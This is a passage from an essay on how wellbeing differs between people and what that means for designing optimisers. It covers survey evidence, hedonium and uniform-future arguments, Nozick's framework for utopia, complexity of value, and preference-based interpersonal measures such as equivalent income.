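*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), an earlier survey of 4,608 Americans, found similar agreement between groups. It estimated weights for 113 personal aspects, and the weights of different groups correlated at between 0.86 and 0.91. There were exceptions, such as a sense of purpose, which ranked 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among everyone else. But the survey pooled a few choices from each person, so it could compare only group averages. Two groups can have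 nearly identical averages while the people within each disagree strongly, as the 2025 survey found. An employer or an app that personalises by age bracket or sex would miss these differences between individuals.

All these choices were hypothetical, and people may have given answers that look good. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that social desirability explains about 15% of the variation in typical weights across aspects. Since most people know which answers look good, this bias probably makes respondents seem more alike than they are. Both surveys also covered only one country, which is a bigger limitation.

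### Which kind of life people would choose

*A psychologically rich life* (2021), by Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate, argues that research on the good life has concentrated on happiness and meaning and neglected a third quality, psychological richness. A psychologically rich life is full of varied, interesting experiences, some of them unpleasant, that change how a person sees things.

Oishi and his colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich life. Depending on the country, 49.7% to 69.9% chose the happy life and 14.2% to 38.5% chose the meaningful one, according to Scientific American. Quartz reports that 7% chose the psychologically rich life in Singapore, and 16% or 17% did in Japan, Korea, India and Germany.

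In a forced choice, someone who finds happiness slightly more attractive than meaning gives the same answer as someone who cares only about happiness, so the percentages don't show how much anyone would lose by getting their second choice. They do show that no single kind of life is preferred everywhere by a large enough margin to justify ignoring the others. In Singapore, for example, about one person in fourteen would pick the psychologically rich life.

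That minority could do badly under an objective that adds up pleasant feelings and subtracts unpleasant ones. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) studied which emotions go with each kind of life in samples of 158 and 435 people. Satisfaction and a lack of regret went with the happy life. Grief went with the psychologically rich life in both samples, as did passion and delight in one and thrill and compassion in the other. People presumably don't choose such a life for the grief, but an optimiser that removed every likely source of grief might also remove much of the variety.

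### How the same experience affects different people

Suppose a researcher raises the noise in Ana and Ben's office from level 4 to level 6. Under their formulas, Ana's score falls from 6 to −6 and Ben's rises from −6 to 6. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that noise doesn't matter, even though each score changed by 12 points.

The effect on each person is the average effect plus that person's deviation from it. The deviations add up to zero by definition, however large they are, so a researcher can't infer their size from the average. The average effect of noise could be zero because noise affects nobody, or because it helps some people and harms others. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher can measure the same people many times, with and without the noise.

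In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15 to report on their phones, six times a day for a week, how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. The adolescents returned 2,155 reports. The researchers detected no average link between using social media and feeling better or worse. But after passive use, which means looking at posts or messages without replying, 46% of the adolescents felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt neither. The researchers counted an adolescent as feeling better or worse if the correlation between their use and their happiness was at least 0.10 in either direction.

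Those percentages, which later articles often repeat, are less certain than they look. Each adolescent supplied about 34 reports. A simple correlation calculated from 34 reports will fall outside −0.10 to 0.10 more than half the time by chance when the true correlation is zero. So the percentages don't show that 46% of teenagers benefit.

Chance can't easily explain the whole result, though. It would lower as many adolescents' results as it raised, and a model that let the effect vary between adolescents fitted the reports clearly better than one that didn't. In that model, the average effect is 0.14 points of happiness, on a scale where the typical answer was 5.6, and the standard deviation between adolescents is about 0.33. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, the effect is negative for roughly a third of adolescents.

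Beyens and colleagues also found detectable variation between individuals in only two of six comparisons. The six comparisons covered social media overall, Instagram and WhatsApp, each by whether adolescents had used it and for how long. Active use, such as sending messages, showed no detectable variation. The study can't establish cause either, because being cheerful or bored may make a teenager more likely to pick up a phone.

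Later work found smaller effects. Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues, in *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem* (2021), followed 387 adolescents for three weeks. Social media had little or no effect on self-esteem for 88% of them, a positive effect for 4% and a negative effect for 8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which measured momentary happiness, but three weeks of reports give a less noisy estimate for each person than one week does. *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral* suggests that such individual differences probably explain why large studies of digital media keep reporting contradictory averages. Most plausibly, social media makes little difference to most adolescents from one hour to the next, but helps some of the rest and harms others. If so, applying one rule to all adolescents would be a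 small mistake for most of them and a significant one for a minority.

### Needs that everyone may share

The best-developed case for common needs is self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to build in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the theory, everyone needs autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (feeling close to other people). In the theory, these needs work like nutritional ones, so closeness to others is good even for someone who says they don't care about it, just as vitamin C is good for people who hate oranges.

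The claim can be tested by modelling a person's wellbeing as b₁S + b₂D + b₃(S × D), where S is how fully their need is satisfied and D is how strongly they desire that satisfaction. If satisfaction does more for people who desire it more, b₃ is positive. Self-determination theory predicts that b₁ is positive and b₃ is zero.

Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015), with 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need was associated with higher wellbeing, and frustration of each with more distress, about equally strongly in all four countries. How strongly people wanted a need met made no detectable difference to these links.

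This is good evidence for b₁ but weaker evidence for b₃, because an interaction is much harder to detect than a main effect and a study can easily miss a modest one. The results also depend on how researchers measure desire. Hofer and Busch, in *Satisfying One's Needs for Competence and Relatedness* (2011), used implicit motives, which psychologists score from the stories people make up about ambiguous pictures rather than from what they say about themselves. With that measure, strength did matter. Satisfying a need went with more satisfaction in the matching part of life for people whose motive was strong. Both results would follow if everyone gains from friends and some people gain considerably more than others.

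Even if Ana and Ben had an identical need for relatedness, the same evening wouldn't suit them both, because they meet that need in different ways. The needs people share are described too abstractly to determine where to set the volume.

The largest search for shared patterns is the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Its questions cover happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites two patterns that hold widely in the study, the importance of social connection and of childhood experience, along with trade-offs that depend on context. In the first results, published in *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), flourishing averaged over all the countries was fairly flat until about age 50 and then rose, but in Poland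 and Tanzania it fell with age. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, although Japan is much richer. Differences in how people answer such questions may explain part of this ranking.

These shared patterns are averages, so the office example applies to them too. If people with close relationships flourish more on average in every country, relationships are probably good for most people everywhere. But some people could still do better with less company, and we can't identify them from a first wave of survey answers.

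### Whether the highest happiness is the best target

Two lines of evidence complicate the view that, despite all these differences, everyone should be as happy as possible by whatever route suits them.

*The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (Oishi, Diener and Lucas, 2007) used large surveys and studies that followed people over time to compare the happiest people with those just below them. The happiest did best in close relationships and voluntary work, while those slightly less happy did best in income, education and political participation. A possible explanation is that mild discontent pushes people to improve their grades or pay but mostly harms their marriages.

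How far this finding counts against maximising happiness depends on the theory of wellbeing. It isn't a problem for hedonists, because the happiest people already have the best feelings. It is more of a problem for objective list theories that include knowledge or achievement, since the happiest people come second on those. The finding also describes averages, and the direction of causation is uncertain.

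Many people also don't want the highest possible life satisfaction. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed two large studies that asked people in 61 countries what level of life satisfaction would be ideal. They conclude that aiming for the top of the scale is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Elsewhere, people more often choose a moderate ideal and may care as much about harmony, meaning or spirituality. On a preference theory, an optimiser that pushed everyone's satisfaction towards the maximum would overshoot for many people. A hedonist would reply that these people have misjudged what is good for them.

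### A common floor and individual settings

A designer might hope to use this research to find a minimum that applies to everyone and a range within which each person gets their own setting.

The evidence is fairly good on what belongs in the floor. Health, financial security and close relationships rank high across the American groups that Benjamin and colleagues compared, and frustrated needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were associated with distress in all four of the countries that Chen and colleagues studied. The evidence is much weaker on how high the floor should be. These studies estimate how much wellbeing rises with a little more of something, but they don't identify a point below which a life goes badly, so someone has to choose that point on other grounds.

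People plainly differ in how individual settings affect them, sometimes in the direction of the effect as well as its size. But no study here gives a usable range for any particular setting, and knowing a person's demographic group barely narrows it. The optimiser therefore has to learn about each person individually, which is slow. Estimating one adolescent's correlation between social media and happiness to within 0.10 in either direction, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 reports. At the rate Beyens and colleagues used, that means answering six surveys a day for nine weeks, and the correlation may change during that time.

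## Whether one state could be best for everyone

An optimiser needs weeks of reports to learn one person's best settings only because it has to take that person as given. A more powerful optimiser could choose which people or artificial minds exist, and pick whichever kind needs the fewest resources to be happy. Taken to the limit, this would fill the world with copies of one ideal experience. Few people find that world attractive, but it follows from three premises that each look reasonable.

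### The argument for a single target

1. Only experience matters. An outcome is good to the extent that the experiences in it feel good.
2. Some arrangement of matter and energy yields more good experience per unit of resources than any other.
3. Value adds up across places. How much a region contributes to the total doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere.

If an optimiser can turn its resources into any arrangement, it gets the best outcome by making as many copies as it can of the arrangement that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources.

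*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest argument that adding up value leads to repetition. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider moral views on which value is linear, so that twice the resources can produce twice the value, and separable, so that each parcel of resources contributes independently. They argue that, on such a view, the best possible future must repeat a single "value-efficient" arrangement as many times as it can. This arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which collects the essay with others, adds that two arrangements could tie exactly, though this is unlikely. It credits Carl Shulman with the word "hedonium" for the arrangement that someone who wants to maximise total pleasure would repeat.

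Suppose an optimiser has 100 units of resources. One kind of life yields 5 points of value per unit and another yields 4.9. Spending everything on the first gives 500 points, and splitting the resources equally gives 495. The optimiser therefore makes only the first kind, and would do so however small the gap was.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others. Part of their evidence is a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence for a claim about all possible minds. But any gap between the best use and the rest is enough to produce uniformity, and a larger gap only means that more is lost by departing from it.

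Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that one state is best for everyone. Ana still does best at level 2 and Ben at level 8. The optimiser reaches a single state by using Ana's and Ben's resources for something else. The conclusion is therefore about which lives to create, and it would hold no matter how much existing people differed.

### What gets repeated

Hedonists are the most likely to defend the first premise, though it goes a little further than hedonism, since it also denies that things like art and wilderness have value of their own. List theorists reject it. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a future full of "happiness machines", which are in constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If a theorist's list includes autonomy and growth, that future lacks almost everything worth having. But if hedonism is true, a future of friendship, striving and discovery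 wastes resources that could have run happiness machines. The theories roughly agree about ordinary lives, but not once someone can design the beings who live them.

Rejecting the first premise doesn't get rid of repetition, because the other two premises still apply to the goods that list theorists value instead. A reader's comment on MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* shows how. Suppose relationships are on the list, and a relationship with a clone of oneself is worth less than one with somebody different. The optimiser then has to make communities of people who differ instead of copies of one happy person, but at a large enough scale it could still copy the best community over and over. The commenter finds this much less troubling, and many others will too, because even in a universe of a million identical Earths, each Earth would contain a great deal of difference.

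Preference theorists also reject the first premise, because people usually want some things outside their own experience. But an optimiser that can design minds could make beings with one overwhelming desire that takes no effort to satisfy, such as a desire for stones to fall when dropped. A theory that simply counts satisfied desires would rank a world of such beings very highly, so a preference theorist needs a reason to discount such desires.

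The second premise also assumes that there is a unit of value to divide by the resources. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* questions whether desires provide one. Bentham could say that a pleasure is twice as good if it lasts twice as long, because it adds twice as much pleasure to the world. But a desire can be satisfied without anyone feeling anything, so there may be no experience that adds up over time.

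### Whether another copy is worth as much as the first

The third premise requires identical copies to count separately. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than one. This is plausible, since a second brain in agony surely makes things worse. MacAskill points out that denying that identical copies count separately wouldn't produce a varied world. If exact copies added no value but near copies did, the optimiser would make a vast number of blissful lives differing only in the colour of some background object.

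People who object to adding up wellbeing can't easily avoid this conclusion, because Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, derives a similar one without any sums. It uses the Pareto principle and a second principle, Anonymity, on which two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at every level of wellbeing. The argument starts with a world of excellent lives that are all different and not quite equally good. By the Pareto principle, raising everyone to the level of the best-off person makes this world better. A third world contains the same number of people, all of them copies of that best-off person. It has as many people at each level of wellbeing as the improved world, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world. Leximin, which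 always puts the worst-off first, satisfies both principles, so anyone who accepts it must accept this result too.

The middle step of the proof shows that a world where everyone is different and has the top score ties with the world of copies, so sameness has no advantage in itself. Copying does better when repeating one excellent life takes fewer resources than bringing many different lives up to the same standard.

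MacAskill's alternative is to give further lives less value as similar ones accumulate. In a toy version, x points of wellbeing from one kind of life contribute x/(x + 1) to the value of the world. (The toy version also lets each kind of life count towards similar kinds, which doesn't affect the point here.) If the optimiser with 100 units of resources spends everything on the better kind of life, the value is 500/501, or just under 1. If it splits the resources evenly, the value is 250/251 + 245/246, or about 1.99, so the second kind is now well worth making. The limit has to apply to each kind separately. With a single limit on the value of all wellbeing, the optimiser would still prefer a higher total, and so would still prefer copies.

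The best argument for such a view starts within a single life. Offered an extremely long life, most people would choose a range of wonderful experiences over their single best moment repeated endlessly, even if they would never get bored. If variety is valuable within a life, it may also be valuable across lives. MacAskill also compares lives to works of art, where the first *David* seems to be worth more than the thousandth replica.

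Some of MacAskill's readers think the uniform world is best. Elliott Thornley makes a sharper objection, that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes particular people worse off and nobody better off, so it is hard to see whom the variety is for. MacAskill replies that a person who chooses a varied life also makes some moments of it less good than they could have been, for the sake of the whole, and that the boundaries between people may matter less than we think. This defence treats Ana and Ben as parts of one large life, which is awkward for anyone who objected to the uniform world because it ignores individuals. Another problem is that if bad experiences also count for less as they accumulate, adding more suffering of the same kind hardly matters in a world that already contains a lot of it. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view is that it has difficulty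 handling very bad worlds.

Still, the dispute shows that the best world may not be one in which each person lives the life that is best for them. Everyone might correctly judge that the same life would be best for them, yet together prefer a world in which they lead different lives.

### Remaking people to fit the objective

An optimiser could also alter people, a middle option between leaving them as they are and replacing them with hedonium. Sharing level 5 gives Ana and Ben 1 point each. If the optimiser changes Ben's best level from 8 to 2 and sets the room to level 2, both score 10. The total rises from 2 to 20, the same as with separate rooms. If the second room costs anything, altering Ben is the better option for the optimiser. Recommendation systems that shift what their users want may already do something like this on a small scale.

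The formula permits this, and it seems to be a Pareto improvement because Ana and Ben both end up with higher scores. But that conclusion depends on comparing a score from Ben's old formula with one from his new formula. If the formula records his preferences, a room at level 2 is worth −26 to him by his present preferences. An objective that judged every outcome by people's present preferences would therefore not change him.

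But such a rule would also count against changes that people are later glad of. The climber who came to love chess might have rated a life of chess very low beforehand. And Ben's present preferences could favour the change, if he is tired of being the only person in the office who wants the radio on. A more promising rule would allow the change only if Ben agrees to it now, knowing what it involves.

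A hedonist can't appeal to Ben's present preferences, except as evidence of how he will feel. If level 2 feels as good to the altered Ben as level 8 did to the old one, then for the hedonist he has lost nothing. List theorists can put autonomy on the list, but other goods can still outweigh its loss. Suppose altering Ben against his will lowers his wellbeing by 3 points. The total is then 17, which is worse than separate rooms if providing the second room lowers the total by less than 3 points, but still far better than sharing level 5.

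Ruling out the alteration, however large the gain, requires a constraint outside the score. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that introduced the experience machine, opens with the claim that individuals have rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls famously bold. Nozick argues that using someone for others' benefit ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has", in a passage quoted in Reason's review, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. For an optimiser, a right removes options before scoring begins, as the staffing rules in Suita do. It is harder to say where the right comes from, and the Reason review criticises Nozick for saying little about it.

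Rights also protect only people who exist. An employer who waits for Ben to retire and then hires someone who likes quiet has not altered anyone. On a larger scale, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed "super-beneficiaries", beings that would be better than any human at turning resources into their own wellbeing. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they conflate this with a different possibility, that digital minds would outweigh humans simply by being numerous. Either possibility would lead an optimiser that maximises total wellbeing to favour creating digital minds over humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a gentler version, in which people engineer their own and their children's preferences until they are highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances and nobody complains.

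A theory of wellbeing can explain what is good for Ben, or for the person who replaces him, without settling which of them should exist. An objective meant to serve people's differences therefore also needs a constraint on altering people without their agreement. It needs some view about which people to create as well, which is much harder to write.

### Mill and Nozick on unlike people

The classic case against a single way of life, in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), takes people's existing differences as given. One chapter presents individuality as an element of wellbeing. Mill argues that people need different conditions to develop, just as different plants need different climates, and that the same way of life can help one person and hinder another. He compares a life to a coat, which fits a man only if it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. He adds that nobody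 can know in advance which ways of living are worthwhile, so people should be free to try them as long as they don't injure others.

Mill's comparison with plants would lose its force if an optimiser could make everyone alike or already knew what each person needed. His argument from experiment would lose its force once the experiments were over. His further claim, that developing one's own character is itself part of living well, would hold in both cases. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a similar point against MacAskill's idea of mapping all possible experiences and covering the map. It argues that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about. A planner who supplied the finished variety would leave out that process. A hedonist can accept this as a good description of how people find happiness today but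 deny that the process has any value once an easier route exists.

Nozick appeals to the differences between people. As the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* recounts, he lists Elizabeth Taylor, Bertrand Russell, Socrates, Ted Williams, Buddha, Picasso and some thirty others, ending with the reader and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. It is very hard to answer yes if a kind of life means a daily routine, a set of companions and a line of work. A defender of the single target can reply that painting and meditation were only the ways Picasso and Buddha reached good experiences, and that the same perfect experience would have been better for both. The list is therefore strong evidence that no one set of surroundings is best for everyone, but much weaker evidence against hedonism.

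Nozick also built a model that turns this point into a definition of utopia. In the model, you can create any world you like, including its inhabitants. Each inhabitant can do the same, and can leave your world for one of their own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would be stable. The philosopher Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that a world in this model is a utopia if and only if it is stable.

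If Ana and Ben care only about the level of stimulation, no world they share can be stable. Both would leave a world at level 5, and Ben would leave a world at level 2 for one at level 8. A world of people like Ana is stable at level 2, and a world of people like Ben is stable at level 8. Bader concludes more generally that there are many best worlds, each of which can be best for everybody in it, though none is best for everybody. Nozick then proposes real communities that people could join and leave in the same way.

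The corollary is limited in two ways. Bader notes that diversity has no value of its own in the model, and that a single uniform community would be the right result if everyone's preferences agreed. Whether a world counts as a utopia in the model also depends only on its institutions, such as laws and forms of ownership. People who want different lives can therefore share a utopia if they agree on its institutions, and a utopia in this sense could still be a miserable place.

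More importantly, the model has to exclude the kind of alteration that suited Ben to level 2. Nobody may specify the preferences of the people they imagine. Otherwise they could imagine a world whose inhabitants all consider it the best possible, and it would automatically count as a utopia. Bader adds that preferences must stay fixed while we compare institutions, because otherwise the standard of comparison would change. These are good reasons to restrict the model, since the restrictions keep the definition informative, but they don't show that it is wrong to change what people want. Nozick's objection to that has to come from his theory of rights, although he intended the argument about utopia to work without it.

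### Complexity of value

Another argument against the single target is that it is too simple. In *Complexity of value*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no short description of a goal would lead to acceptably good results if it were written into an AI system that then learned nothing more from people. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement, and adventure and novelty.

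Yudkowsky argues that such a list can be reduced to one item, with the rest treated as means to it, only if the optimiser is weak. An optimiser that can only give people slightly more freedom may do so to make them happier. A powerful optimiser whose only goal was happiness would not need to give people freedom, and would instead make a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

He divides the thesis into three claims: the things we value involve many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and value is fragile, meaning that a description with a small part missing can lose nearly all the value. For example, a description might include everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

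His best-known illustration of fragility, which MacAskill quotes, is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing repeatedly. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it for ever. The repetition doesn't feel tedious to the mind, so a hedonist who adds up pleasure would see nothing wrong. The example shows what follows from leaving novelty off the list of values, but it persuades only people who already think novelty belongs there.

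Katja Grace has made a different criticism, that specifying something a good deal better than endless replay doesn't seem very hard. She has a point, since a designer who noticed the problem could require variety. MacAskill answers that a little variety may not be enough. If value depends on covering the whole range of worthwhile experiences, a joyful and diverse future could still miss most of that range by including only lives that resemble human ones. This answer relies on his own theory of variety, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that theory.

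The claim that no simple principle will work also has a weakness. Yudkowsky supports it partly by observing that most long strings of data have no short summary. That is true of strings picked at random, but human values aren't random, and hedonism is a serious attempt to summarise them. The observation is a reason to distrust any particular summary, but it doesn't show that every summary must fail. The claim also doesn't imply that people differ, since a good life could take a thousand pages to describe and still be the same for everybody.

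### Narrow targets

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how a future could be good in most respects and still fall far short of the best possible one. The value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each averages 0.5, so their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach at least half that higher value.

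One factor near zero is enough to make the product small, even when the others are high. *Better Futures* gives an example with six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

The result depends mostly on multiplying the five factors. If the value of the future were their average instead, a typical future would score 0.5. Multiplying makes sense if the factors are useless without one another, as pleasure would be without anyone conscious to feel it. It makes less sense for beauty and friendship, since a world without art could still be good for friends. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If the same wisdom or luck determined all five, so that they always had the same value, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times the average for independent factors.

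The model also leaves out anyone who is trying to do well on all five. *No Easy Eutopia* defines a narrow target as one that futures rarely hit without a serious effort to bring about the best outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that people will miss a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

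A narrow target can also require people's lives to differ. When diversity is one of the factors, a world of identical happy people scores close to zero, and the few futures that score well are varied. Differences between people can also make a target narrow. Suppose ten people each have a dial for their own level of stimulation, running from 0 to 10, and each person's score follows the same kind of formula as Ana's and Ben's. A person scores at least 9 if their dial is within one step of their best level. Provided nobody's best level is too close to either end, a random setting achieves this one time in five. If all ten people had the same best level and shared one dial, a random setting would suit all of them one time in five. With ten separate best levels and ten dials set at random, it would suit all of them about once in ten million tries, although someone who first asked each person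 for their best level could easily set all ten dials correctly.

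## Giving each person a comparable wellbeing score

Setting separate dials only requires asking each person which level is best for them. Once people share something, such as a loudspeaker, a hospital budget or a limited number of Sundays off, helping Ana can leave Ben worse off. The optimiser then has to compare her gain with his loss, or determine which of them is worse off to begin with. The formulas for Ana and Ben allowed such comparisons only because their numbers were assumed to be comparable. A real wellbeing measure needs an argument that different people's scores are comparable.

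### Two conditions on the measure

Adler and Decancq define a history (a, R) as an attribute bundle a paired with a preference R. They defend two conditions on the numbers that w assigns to histories.

The Same History Principle holds that two people with the same history, meaning the same attribute bundle and the same preference, are equally well off. This is hard to deny if the history contains everything that matters for wellbeing, since nothing else could make one of them better off. But two colleagues might have the same recorded pay, hours, health and preferences, while one of them has migraines that the bundle leaves out. In that case, an analyst should add migraines to the bundle rather than give up the principle.

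The principle also supports comparisons of gains between people. Suppose Ana would gain more from a quiet office than from a pay rise, and Ben's histories before and after his own pay rise would be exactly the same as Ana's before and after hers. Then the quiet office would do more for Ana than the pay rise would for Ben. Anyone who accepts comparisons of gains within one life therefore has no good reason to reject all comparisons between lives.

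The Deference Principle holds that w(a, R) ≥ w(a*, R) if and only if someone with preference R likes a at least as much as a*. Adler and Decancq base it on autonomy. If Philippe prefers his present life to the one a planner has in mind for him, but the planner scores the new life higher, the planner is substituting their own judgement for his. The principle applies to laundered preferences, so it doesn't require the planner to follow Philippe's factual mistakes. List theorists still reject it because, if the girl who gave up on school wouldn't want schooling even after her preferences were laundered, the principle rules out counting her missed schooling as a loss.

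Even together, the two principles barely constrain comparisons between people who want different things. Someone could multiply every score in Ben's formula by 100, leave Ana's unchanged, and still satisfy both principles. A method for comparing Ana with Ben has to go beyond these principles, and the two main preference-based methods do so in different ways.

### Equivalent income

The equivalence approach asks what other situation a person would find exactly as good as their own. Its best-known version, equivalent income, has four steps:

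1. Split the person's bundle into income, y, and everything else, b, such as health and company.
2. Choose a reference level b₀ for everything else, usually the best level, such as full health.
3. Find the income y* at which the person is indifferent between (y, b) and (y*, b₀).
4. Use y* as the person's score.

The gap between y and y* is what the person would pay to reach the reference level. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026) describes this gap as the wellbeing lost by falling short of that level, expressed in money.

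Suppose Dina earns 30,000 and Eli earns 24,000, and both have the same impairment. Dina would give up 12,000 a year for full health, and Eli would give up 2,000. Their equivalent incomes are 18,000 and 22,000, so Dina counts as worse off although she earns more.

The rule that someone with more money and no worse health is better off can favour either Dina or Eli, depending on which situations are compared. In their actual lives it favours Dina, so many people will object to giving Eli the higher score. But Dina finds her life exactly as good as having 18,000 and full health, and Eli finds his exactly as good as having 22,000 and full health. Between those two situations, the same rule favours Eli. Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy proved that when preferences differ, no measure can both follow them and always favour the person with more of everything. Equivalent income keeps the "more is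 better" rule only for people at the reference level.

The ranking of Dina and Eli therefore depends on that level. Suppose each would pay in proportion to how much they recover, so that Dina would pay 6,000 for half a recovery and Eli would pay 1,000.

| Reference level of health | Dina's score | Eli's score | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their present impairment | 30,000 | 24,000 | Eli |
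| Half recovered | 24,000 | 23,000 | Eli |
| 60% recovered | 22,800 | 22,800 | Neither |
| Full health | 18,000 | 22,000 | Dina |

Adler and Decancq report an argument by Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert for using full health as the reference level. It seems reasonable to compare healthy people's incomes without asking how much each person would mind being ill. For ill people, how much they mind the illness is part of how bad it is for them. This is a good argument for health, where nearly everyone agrees on the best level, but it doesn't carry over directly to noise, where Ana and Ben disagree. Some economists therefore allow individual reference levels. Ana's would be 2 and Ben's 8, and each person's score would be their income minus what they would pay to move from the shared level to their own best one.

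The reference can also be a whole bundle. A person's score is then the fraction of that bundle that they would find as good as what they have. In poverty research, the reference bundle can consist of the poverty threshold for each attribute, so someone who scores below 1 is poor by their own trade-offs.

A badly chosen reference can give perverse results. *Measuring well being and lives worth living* (2019) shows this for length of life. Suppose two people each have 20,000 a year and will die at 50, and the reference is a life of 90 years. One enjoys life and would accept 15,000 a year in exchange for the extra forty years. The other finds life at 20,000 a year worse than nothing, and would need 26,000 a year for a life of 90 years to be no worse than the one they have. Their equivalent incomes are 15,000 and 26,000, so the person who finds life not worth living counts as better off.

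Scoring people's wellbeing also requires deciding how far apart the scores should be. Taking the square root of every equivalent income would keep Dina and Eli in the same order, but an extra 1,000 would then raise the score of someone with a low equivalent income more than that of someone with a high one. Adler and Decancq treat the choice of spacing as a moral judgement, since people's preferences don't determine it.

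To apply the method, researchers need to estimate what people would trade. Nobody can buy full health, so researchers usually have to ask people. Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues did this in a pilot survey, reported in *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care*, and used the answers to decide how much weight to give each person's gains. On a larger scale, Decancq and Schokkaert found that the growth of wellbeing in Europe looks remarkably different when equivalent incomes include other parts of life and the calculation gives weight to inequality.

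### Scores from choices between lotteries

The other preference-based method uses people's attitudes to risk and relies on a result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's choices between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

We can find a person's utilities by asking them to make a hypothetical choice. For example, they could choose between a middle bundle of 24,000 a year in full health for certain and a gamble. The gamble yields a high bundle of 60,000 a year in full health with probability p, and otherwise a low bundle of destitution with severe illness. If they are indifferent when p is 0.9, the middle bundle's utility is nine tenths of the way from low to high.

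The zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. The wellbeing score is therefore w(a, R) = s × u(a) + t, where u is the person's utility function, s is a positive number that sets the size of their unit, and t sets their zero. Choices between lotteries fix u but not s or t. Matthew Adler suggests fixing s and t by finding a high and a low bundle that are each equally good for everyone, whatever their preferences. If those bundles score 100 and 0, the person in the example gets 90 for the middle bundle.

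John Harsanyi, who began this line of work, described a spectator who compares lives by imagining being in each person's position. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* raises two problems with this idea. The spectator can't take on some attributes without becoming a different person, and might also prefer one life to another for moral or other reasons unrelated to wellbeing.

Adler's version doesn't require a spectator to imagine being in each person's place, but it makes the score depend on how cautious the person is about risk. Suppose two people rank all certain bundles the same way, but the cautious one is indifferent at p = 0.9 and the bold one at p = 0.5. If both have the middle bundle, 24,000 and full health, the cautious person scores 90 and the bold person 50. Equivalent income would give them the same score. The gap also depends on which two bundles the analyst uses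 as anchors. If the low and middle bundles are set at 0 and 50 for everyone, the two people tie at the middle bundle, but the high bundle scores about 56 for the cautious person and 100 for the bold one.

Adler argues that wellbeing scores must take account of people's attitudes to risk. Suppose the two people had the same wellbeing in every bundle. A 70% chance of the high bundle would then give both of them the same chances of the same levels of wellbeing, so it should be equally good for both. But the cautious person prefers the middle bundle to this gamble, and the bold person prefers the gamble. If both are right about what is good for them, the gamble is worse than the middle bundle for the cautious person and better for the bold one, which contradicts the supposition. Adler concludes that their wellbeing must differ in at least one bundle.

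Fleurbaey replies that a history contains no uncertainty, so a person's feelings about gambles don't affect how well it goes for them. The method also assumes that people are indifferent to an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of wellbeing. If the cautious person hates gambling itself, their choices reflect that as well as how much each bundle would benefit them. Lottery preferences seem clearly relevant when an optimiser has to take a risk on one person's behalf, but it is less clear that they should determine which of two people needs help more.

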